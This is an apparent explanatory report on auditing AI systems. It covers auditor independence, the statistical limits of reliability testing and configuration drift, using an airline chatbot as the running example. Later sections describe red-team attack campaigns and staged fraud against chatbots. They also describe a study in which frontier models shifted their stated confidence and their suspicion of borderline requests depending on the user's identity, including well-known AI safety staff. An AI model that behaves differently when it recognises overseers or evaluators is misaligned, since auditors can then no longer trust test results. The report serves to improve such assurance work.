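On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal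 requirements.

This design includes two of the critics' demands. The outside auditor reports to independent directors, and those directors are supposed to follow up the findings. But the accord does not define who counts as a qualified or independent auditor. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore honour the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In Desai's example, an audit firm agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped to design and reports favourably. Customers then mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

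Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. But the omission is real. ISO/IEC 42006 already bars certifiers that follow it from giving AI management advice to the clients they certify, but the accord does not require its auditors to follow that or any other standard.

The accord applies only to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, but it could also affect the airline. The airline's supplier might advertise that an independent auditor had assessed its controls, and the airline might repeat this to passengers, who could reasonably take it to mean that someone had checked the refund advice.

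### Remedies that other industries have tried

The mildest remedy is disclosure of assessors' commercial relationships, which Desai wants them to make before they start work. Disclosure gives readers a reason for caution, but they may not be cautious enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Professional auditors have reputations to protect and may behave differently from advisers in a laboratory game, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

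A stricter rule temporarily excludes auditors with conflicts of interest. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an audit firm must wait a year before auditing a company that has hired a member of the firm's audit staff into a top executive or finance post. Congress introduced this rule together with inspections and several other reforms, so its effect is hard to isolate.

Waiting periods also miss some conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In one invented case, a founder leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who stays at the company, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's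 charity. Their father has also invested in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Tighter rules could deal with the shares and the job offer. But Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if nobody in the family owns shares. Such rules could not easily remove that incentive. Laws that give evaluators a right of access would help more than any declaration of interests.

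A third option is to publish audit results. Manheim and colleagues recommend following the US Food and Drug Administration, which inspects drug makers regularly and makes the results public. Publication makes it harder for a company to hide a bad report, though it doesn't always improve safety. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and an influential study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that better data did not support this result. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading saw the same fall after a large salmonella outbreak ended.

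The most direct remedy is to change who pays. Credit rating agencies offer a useful comparison. They once charged the investors who used their ratings, and later began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

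An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, tested making auditors less dependent on the factories they audited. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

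This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, and that fixing those incentives can change what companies do. It doesn't show that a payment pool would be enough on its own, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and repeat measurements. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle funding and accreditation for AI evaluators. That clearinghouse could provide the pool, but someone would still have to repeat some of the tests.

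In the airline example, a regulator could collect a fee from every company with a customer-service chatbot, assign auditors by lottery and have a second team regrade a random tenth of the conversations. The Gujarat inspectors could catch a false reading because they measured the same chimney against the same legal limit. The second team would need an equally firm definition of a wrong refund answer, or the first auditor could dismiss any discrepancy as a difference of opinion.

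## The view that tests can support only modest claims about reliability

Even an auditor whom a regulator assigns by lottery and pays from a central pool, and who therefore has no reason to flatter the airline, has to judge a million conversations a month from the few hundred or few thousand they have time to test. Engineers who study software reliability have argued since the early 1990s that such limited testing restricts what anyone can justifiably claim, however independent or skilled the tester. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

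### Aircraft software and a billion hours of testing

The argument began with software on which lives depend. The target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 airliners that only just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what evidence could show that a program met it.

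They considered the best result a tester could hope for, in which the program runs for a time *t*₀ without failing. If the observer had no prior opinion of the program, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

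The observer could instead start with a high opinion of the program. But someone who tests for 1,000 hours can claim a median of a million hours before the next failure only if they already believed roughly that figure before the test, so the test adds almost nothing.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Running one copy of such a system until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

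Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough to support strong claims about reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so engineers remove them first. The faults that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the limit to a shortage of information, so a better statistical model would not remove it.

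A good track record is weak evidence too. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, and an observer had no prior opinion of it, the expected probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system misses its target.

The airline is in an easier position than an aircraft maker because it doesn't need a failure rate of one in a billion and can run thousands of test conversations at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that their conclusion did not cover systems that operate slowly but can be tested quickly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very large test runs feasible. They said this made doubts about the test set-up, and about how testers decide whether an output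 is right, more important. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. How much a tester can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, so the airline's auditor has to work it out for the airline's own case.

### What a clean result rules out

Assume that the test conversations are independent of each other and that the auditor draws them at random from the conversations customers actually have. By the reliability formula given earlier, the probability of a clean result, meaning no failure in *n* tests, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chatbot's failure rate. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

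(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 600 test conversations contain no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failure is 0.5%. A chatbot that failed seriously in 1 of every 200 conversations would have about a 5% chance of passing all 600. In a month with a million conversations, that rate would mean about 5,000 serious failures. The chatbot may be much better than this, but 600 tests are too few to show it. If auditors calculated such bounds for many systems, the true failure rate would be above the bound at most 5% of the time.

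| Test result | 95% upper bound | Serious failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 200 | 1.5% | 14,900 |
| 0 failures in 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1 failure in 600 | 0.8% | 7,900 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 failures in 3,000 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 0 failures in 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

To claim that serious failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, an auditor needs about 30,000 test conversations with no serious failures. If one serious failure occurs, the auditor needs about 47,000 test conversations in total.

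A chatbot that barely meets the claimed failure rate will usually have at least one serious failure during the test. Even one that fails half as often, in 1 of 20,000 conversations, has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a serious failure. If it fails in 1 of 100,000, the chance is about 74%. The airline therefore needs either a chatbot that fails much less often than the claimed rate or a larger test that allows for a few failures.

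Grading 30,000 simulated conversations may be expensive, even though running them is cheap. If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each, grading them would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year for one full-time employee. The auditor will probably use a language model to grade most of them.

An independent auditor is more likely to choose a fair sample and count every failure, but 600 results with no failures give the same bound no matter who collected them or paid for the audit. Skill helps an auditor design the tests and recognise wrong answers, but even a skilled auditor learns less from 600 representative conversations than from 30,000.

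Inspecting a model's internals does not yet solve this problem. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that black-box statistical testing gives the strongest guarantees attainable for language model systems in real use, because mathematical verification of a model's internals does not scale. They created a programming language in which a tester describes a distribution of prompts and draws independent samples from it. In one trial, they found with 95% confidence that a small model, Qwen-3 (4B), had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. That figure applies only to the adversarial prompts they described. An auditor could use the same method for the airline, but would first have to describe what its customers ask.

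### Missed failures and repeated tests

The bounds in the table assume that the grader detects every serious failure. If it misses a fifth of them, a failure appears in the results with probability 0.8*p*, so the auditor has to divide the bound by 0.8. After 600 apparently clean conversations, the failure rate could be as high as 0.62%, or about 6,200 serious failures a month. Supporting the claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 apparently clean tests.

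A poor grader weakens the evidence far more. If the airline's grader caught only a quarter of serious failures, about the same share as the graders in *Beyond Consensus*, finding none in 600 conversations would be compatible with a failure rate of 2%, or 20,000 serious failures a month.

Tests that resemble each other also weaken the result. Suppose the auditor wrote 24 conversations and had a language model reword each one to make 25 versions. A chatbot that answers one version correctly will probably answer the other 24 correctly, so the auditor learns less from them than from 24 new questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, allows for this with a standard correction called the design effect:

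1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of versions of each conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 600 tests are then worth about 176 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends that testers also model the correlation directly.

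If the grader also misses a fifth of failures, the bound rises to about 2.1%, or 21,000 serious failures a month, even though the auditor would still have recorded no failures in 600 conversations.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Random sampling is an inefficient way to look for faults. Anyone who wants to break the airline's chatbot will ask about cancelled connections and expired vouchers rather than gate numbers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes "debug testing", which looks for failures so that engineers can fix them, from "acceptance testing", which estimates how often the system would fail in use. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, whereas an examiner wants to see something closer to ordinary driving.

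The number of faults that testers find is a poor measure of reliability, because some faults rarely cause a failure. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent about 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2 a year, about ten times as many. Similarly, the airline could gain more from deleting one outdated refund policy than from fixing dozens of oddities that red-teamers had found.

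To estimate reliability, an auditor has to weight each failure by how often customers make that kind of request. In the simplest case, where the system always responds to the same request in the same way, Zhao gives the failure probability as

Σ *F*(*x*) × *P*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the probability of request *x* in the operational profile, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not. A chatbot may answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so for a chatbot *F*(*x*) becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

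The same chatbot can therefore be reliable for some customers and unreliable for others. With the failure rates from the earlier strike example, business travellers who ask about refunds 1% of the time would encounter a serious failure about once in 50,000 conversations. Stranded passengers who ask about refunds half the time would encounter one about once in 2,000.

Two competent testers can also get different results from the same system if their test sets contain different mixes of cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that is right about 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by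 reweighting their cat and dog results to match that ratio.

Reweighting test results to match real traffic lets an auditor concentrate on risky requests and still estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose the auditor runs 5,000 conversations about refunds, with five serious failures, and 5,000 about other subjects, with none. The raw failure rate is 5 in 10,000. If refunds make up only 10% of real traffic, the reweighted estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. However, finding no serious failures in 5,000 conversations about other subjects does not rule out a failure rate of 0.06% there. If those subjects account for 900,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean about 540 more serious failures each month.

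No weighting can make up for requests the auditor never tested. If 1% of customers ask about missed connections with partner airlines and no test covers the subject, the chatbot could get all 10,000 of those conversations wrong every month without affecting the audit's results.

The wording of requests matters as well as their subject. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, shifted the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. An auditor who writes every question in full sentences could overestimate how well the chatbot serves customers who write in fragments.

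Zhao works through an invented case similar to the airline's, a chatbot that answers billing questions. The company will accept the chatbot only if the 95% upper bound on its serious failure rate is below 2.5%. Testing gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the chatbot does not qualify. The true rate could well be below 2.5%, but the company would need more tests to find out.

Zhao presents this framework as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A fraudster who finds a way to extract other passengers' itineraries will use it repeatedly, so the rarity of such requests in last month's traffic doesn't show that they will stay rare.

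### What eight test suites can certify

Kaur applied the zero-failure calculation to eight public suites that developers use to test the safety of AI models. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a suite needs at least 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful answers below 5%. For a harm rate of 0.1% it needs 2,995, and for 0.01% it needs 29,956. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100.

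A clean result on AdvBench, a widely cited suite with 520 prompts, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the model's harm rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would still have a 59% chance of getting a clean result. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms and much too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The harm rates are assumptions and the suites measure different things, so these figures do not rank the suites.

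These bounds apply to the suites' own prompts. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That is a problem for anyone using the suites to predict how a system will behave in ordinary use. The suites may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

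A single observed failure can be more informative than a clean result. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 in 10,000 prompts or to 1 in 20,000, and then runs 520 prompts. A clean result is very likely at either rate, so by Kaur's formula it lowers the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to 49%. One harmful answer is about twice as likely at the worse rate, so finding one raises the probability of that rate to 66%.

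For common failures, a clean result is more informative than a single failure. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the auditor should expect about five or about three harmful answers from 520 prompts, so finding none lowers the probability of the worse rate to 7%. Finding one also lowers it, to 13%, because one is still fewer than expected. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally informative when the worse rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. An airline that hopes for 1 failure in 10,000 should take one confirmed failure more seriously than a clean run of a few hundred tests.

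Kaur also shows where a skilled red team can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. If the team has a 90% chance of succeeding against a dangerously vulnerable system and a 10% chance against an acceptable one, a failed attempt lowers the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers, if a dangerous system gave harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one to half as many.

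The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and an auditor would have to measure the real figures. At the airline, the auditor could give the team a copy of the chatbot with a known leak and record how often the team finds it. Kaur calls this a positive control and reports that almost no laboratory publishes one. The lower figure matters as much as the higher one, because if a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5.

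An attack campaign counts as one trial no matter how many messages the team sends, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A failed campaign is evidence that the chatbot is hard to exploit, but it can't replace the 30,000 conversations.

### Agents that act in several steps

Some failures require several things to go wrong in sequence. To steal a refund, a fraudster might have to convince the chatbot that they are the passenger, open the booking, change the payment card and get the money. An auditor could test each stage separately by starting the chatbot there and attacking it ten times. If all 40 attacks fail, how many attempts could a fraudster make before the chance of a theft exceeded 1%?

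*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of attempts (tries at a single stage) the 40 clean results can cover depends on how much progress the fraudster loses after a failure. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the beginning, the results support a claim covering at least 169 attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If the fraudster keeps all progress, the same results support a claim covering only 10.

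The difference is large because ten failures at each stage cannot rule out a success rate of about 8.8% per stage. At that rate, the chance of passing four stages in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000. A fraudster who keeps their progress after a failure needs only four successes in total, and the chance of getting them within ten attempts is almost 1%.

The record of 40 failures comes from a 2024 evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed every run at all four stages of a task called "Implement paper". The evaluators made no claim about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the evaluators' results to show how much such a claim would depend on whether the agent keeps its progress.

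Their calculation also assumes, without the tests checking it, that success at each stage is never more likely in real use than in the test, whatever happened earlier. A fraudster who has spent 20 minutes in a plausible conversation may find the chatbot easier to persuade than an auditor who starts at the third stage. The calculation also excludes shortcuts, such as a way to obtain a refund without changing the card. The airline can at least control what happens after a failure, for example by making the chatbot verify the customer's identity again after each rejected request.

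### What design and real use can add

Evidence of reliability can also come from sources other than testing, and engineers can sometimes design a system so that it needs less testing. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) describe a tool that proves what a program will do in some regions of its input space and runs random tests in the rest. For some programs with rare failures, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than random testing alone. It works on deterministic programs with simple numerical inputs, so an auditor could not use it on a language model.

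But the airline could leave some decisions to ordinary software. A refund tool that checks every payment against the booking and the fare rules can block one that is not due, even if a customer has persuaded the chatbot to order it. The auditor can examine that small program far more thoroughly than the model. The chatbot could still refuse a valid refund or describe the rules wrongly, and the auditor would have to estimate those failure rates from conversations.

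Real use can also supply far more cases than any test. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their reliability. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

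Waymo's commercial service has since nearly reached the first of those distances. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to its analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also found 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or about three crashes compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% upper confidence bound on a count of three is about eight, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

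Waymo's mileage does not, however, settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. They required 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. For their human benchmark, Kalra and Paddock used all American roads, while Waymo uses only surface streets in the cities it serves. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The software also changed over the several years in which the miles were driven.

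Waymo chose the methods for its own analysis, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require and other researchers can check. It says no comparison with human drivers is perfect, partly because many crashes go unreported. Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, one of the four cities studied, the rate was higher than for human drivers. The two analyses cover different kinds of crash and different periods, but both found a large overall advantage for driverless cars.

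This is good evidence that real use can establish the rates of fairly common failures, but most of the evidence did not exist when Waymo carried its first passengers. The company describes the data as retrospective and judges whether its cars are ready for the road using a separate safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence.

The airline would collect conversations much faster than Waymo collected miles. At a million conversations a month, it would reach 30,000 in about 22 hours. But wrong refund terms are easier to overlook than a crash that injures someone, so the airline would have to pay people to grade a random sample of live conversations.

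The airline's customers would also bear the risk in the meantime. After 600 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 serious failures in the first month of a full launch. If the airline first opened the chatbot to a randomly chosen 1% of customers, the same rate would produce about 50. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that some systems could enter service under less stringent requirements, provided that people openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. If the airline's reviewers graded all 10,000 conversations from the trial month and found no serious failures, the upper bound would fall to 0.03%. The airline could then decide whether up to 300 serious failures a month was acceptable for a full launch.

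## Whether the system tested is the system customers use

When the airline decides to accept up to 300 serious failures a month, it assumes that the chatbot it launches will behave like the one its reviewers graded. The three views of auditing differ on how safe that assumption is. People who expect auditing to mature think better access and continuous monitoring will close most of the gap between the audited system and the one in use. Critics of audits that companies pay for expect companies to exploit the gap by showing auditors whichever version will do best. On the statistical view, a measured failure rate applies only to the system and the mix of requests that produced it, so any later difference in either weakens the claim about failures, even if everyone is honest and the auditor has full access.

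The system an auditor tests can differ from the one customers use because the auditor examined only part of the product, because the product has changed since the audit, or because it behaves differently when someone is testing it.

### A safe model in an unsafe product

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model at the top of public leaderboards may still fail once a company adds its own data, filters and search program. Brundage and colleagues describe several forms of the "abstraction error" mentioned at the start, and all of them could occur with the airline's refund tool.

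"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking riskier ones. An airline might run three versions of its chatbot. The version on the public website can refund up to $100, the one for frequent flyers can refund up to $2,000, and call-centre staff use one that can override the fare rules. An audit of the website version could be correct in every detail and reveal nothing about the versions that could lose the most money. The airline may not mean to mislead anyone, since the public version is the obvious one to audit, but an airline that wanted a flattering report would choose the same version.

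Components that are safe separately can still be unsafe together. Imagine that the refund tool occasionally pays a customer but fails to send the model a confirmation, so the model tries again, as its instructions require. Separate tests would show that the tool pays the right amount and that the model handles failed requests sensibly, but together they pay some customers twice. Brundage and colleagues note that the opposite can also happen, because strong controls can keep a worrying model low-risk. A bad result for the model alone can therefore be misleading too.

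They also warn about companies that protect their public product but leave their internal systems poorly secured. Red-teamers might fail to get any passenger's details out of the chatbot even though the complete conversation logs are stored on a poorly protected server.

Even the standing instructions can change how a model behaves. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers gave 16 models six personas, four of them professional, and asked how they had acquired their expertise. Across 19,200 answers, whether a model disclosed that it was an AI depended heavily on the profession in its instructions. An auditor who tested the airline's rented model without the airline's instructions could easily miss an effect like this.

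Giving the auditor access solves much of this problem. If the airline provides a list of every version of the chatbot and the payments each can make, the auditor can test the riskiest versions as complete systems. The auditor still has to trust that the list is complete or check it against the payment records.

### What Singapore learned from testing whole applications

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot set out to examine finished products. Its rules required an outside firm to test the application as well as any model underneath it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. A person was involved in the normal workflow of 12 applications, so most were under closer supervision than the airline's chatbot would be.

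Most testers used a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test took so much of the time. By the rule of three, a system that passes all 300 of 300 test cases could still have a failure rate of 1%. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. According to AI Verify Foundation, 13 of the 17 projects had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. In four, testers lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application, and in three they struggled to repeat their results.

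An auditor can test the parts of a system together with the whole. For example, Changi General Hospital used an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with an expert's version. It then added checks on the key facts the model had extracted from the reports, and on whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the standard medical guideline, a fixed decision tree. These checks let Softserve trace a wrong recommendation to its source, much as the airline's auditor could use logs of the retrieved refund policies.

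The tests of AskMax, the Changi Airport chatbot, are closest to the airline's case. Both testing firms used replicas of the live system. PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts to a replica, and Guardrails AI ran about 100 conversations on each topic in a replica that included a snapshot of the live knowledge base. Testing a copy was sensible because it avoided the risk of disrupting a service that travellers depend on. But an airport's information changes constantly, so a snapshot goes out of date. The results apply to the live chatbot only as far as the copy still matched it.

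PRISM Eval's tool was also designed mainly for testing models. AI Verify Foundation recommends adding more context-specific attacks when testers use it on complete chatbots with filters. The foundation reports that the industry has no accepted threshold for how robust a public-facing chatbot must be, so the airport had to interpret the results by its own standards.

The pilot showed that outside firms can test complete applications in a few weeks. The organisers did not collect the results, and testers could not use live production data, so the pilot did not show how well those tests predict failures in use. In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, drew on the pilot for the first full version of its voluntary testing guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Companies that follow the guidelines will probably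 test more relevant things, but someone still needs to compare their test results with what happens to customers.

### Changes after the audit

Configuration drift means changes to prompts, filters, tools, data or model version that make the running system differ from the audited one. Brundage and colleagues stress that it can happen even if the model stays the same. The airline might loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless questions, or send some customers to a cheaper model at busy times. If it raises the website chatbot's refund limit from $100 to $1,000 the week after the audit, an error the auditor reasonably rated as minor can cost ten times as much.

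Many small changes can together carry a substantial risk, even if each is unlikely to cause a serious fault. Suppose staff make two changes a week, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a serious new fault. After 35 changes, or about four months, the chance that none has introduced one is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. These figures are invented, but an airline that records its changes and the faults they cause could calculate its own.

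The airline can track changes to the parts it controls. At the time of the audit, it can compute a digital fingerprint of its instructions, policy documents and filter settings. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor can ask for a new one at any time and compare the two. Microsoft advises companies to test the entire system, including the components that don't use AI, whenever they introduce a change. That is good practice for the refund tool, although a company that updates its policy documents every day will need automated tests to keep up.

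The rented model is harder to track because its developer decides when to release new versions and withdraw old ones. New versions are often better, but an auditor can't assume that. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newly released models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved, and almost never complied on extreme topics. Google's had worsened, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without any trick to get around its safeguards. The study did not cover refunds, and a model can get worse in one respect while improving in others. Still, a company that relied on test results for an older Gemini model would have been wrong about the new one.

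An outsider can check whether the model has changed by comparing answers statistically. Brundage and colleagues include such "statistical model signatures" among the methods for moderate assurance (AAL-2). During the audit, the auditor asks the system a fixed set of questions, many times each, and stores the answers, then asks the same questions again later. If the model and its settings are unchanged, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance.

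For example, the audited model might answer "yes" to one question in 140 of 200 runs, and the current model in 110 of 200. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur about once in 500 comparisons, so the auditor has good reason to suspect a change. But with 50 such questions, at least one would differ that much by chance about 9% of the time, so the auditor has to set a stricter threshold. The auditor also needs to keep the questions secret and send them from ordinary accounts at different times of day. Otherwise, a company could send the auditor's questions to the old model and everyone else's to a new one.

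A signature can show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters to customers. It is also insensitive to rare failures. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious failures from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 2 in 10,000. An auditor would need to grade about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The signature might still show that the model was different, and the auditor would then have to decide how much of the audit to repeat.

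Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their conditions change, so each certificate has to name those conditions, such as the model version and safety settings. They compare this with aviation, where an organisation must seek an amended approval if it changes in a way that means it no longer meets the requirements. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change to an AI system. The airline could decide that a new model or a larger refund limit always requires a new audit and that correcting a spelling mistake never does. Rewording an instruction falls between these, and the persona experiment showed that instructions can matter a great deal.

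Better monitoring would therefore shorten the time the airline relies on an outdated result, which supports the view that auditing can mature. But the auditor has to start collecting evidence again each time the system changes materially, and measuring a rare failure takes as many conversations as before.

### Models that respond to who is asking

An auditor could test the right version on the right day and still get unrepresentative answers. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *User awareness in frontier models*, a paper from the non-profit AI lab Transluce, that several leading models respond differently depending on who appears to be using them.

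The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers as the first group, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They ran Anthropic's models inside Claude Code, a programming assistant that passes the user's email address to the model, and added a short note with the user's name and job or employer. Under each identity, they gave the model the same 100 items in each of four tasks: predicting what it would do in an ethical dilemma and rating its confidence in that prediction, estimating its chance of solving very hard exam questions, grading another answer, and responding to borderline harmful requests.

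The average effects were small. The well-known AI figures received lower confidence estimates than ordinary users, by 1.4 percentage points in the dilemmas and 1.5 points for the exam questions. Their grades were also 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented people with the same employers got smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer alone seems to have had some effect.

The effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's stated confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat borderline requests from Emily Bender, a linguist, as suspicious. On average, the model refused the well-known AI figures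 about as often as it refused ordinary users.

The researchers then compared Askell with four control identities on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for her than for ordinary users in 22 of the 24, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. When they repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, AI safety researchers again dominated the list of largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem by avoiding a fixed list of names.

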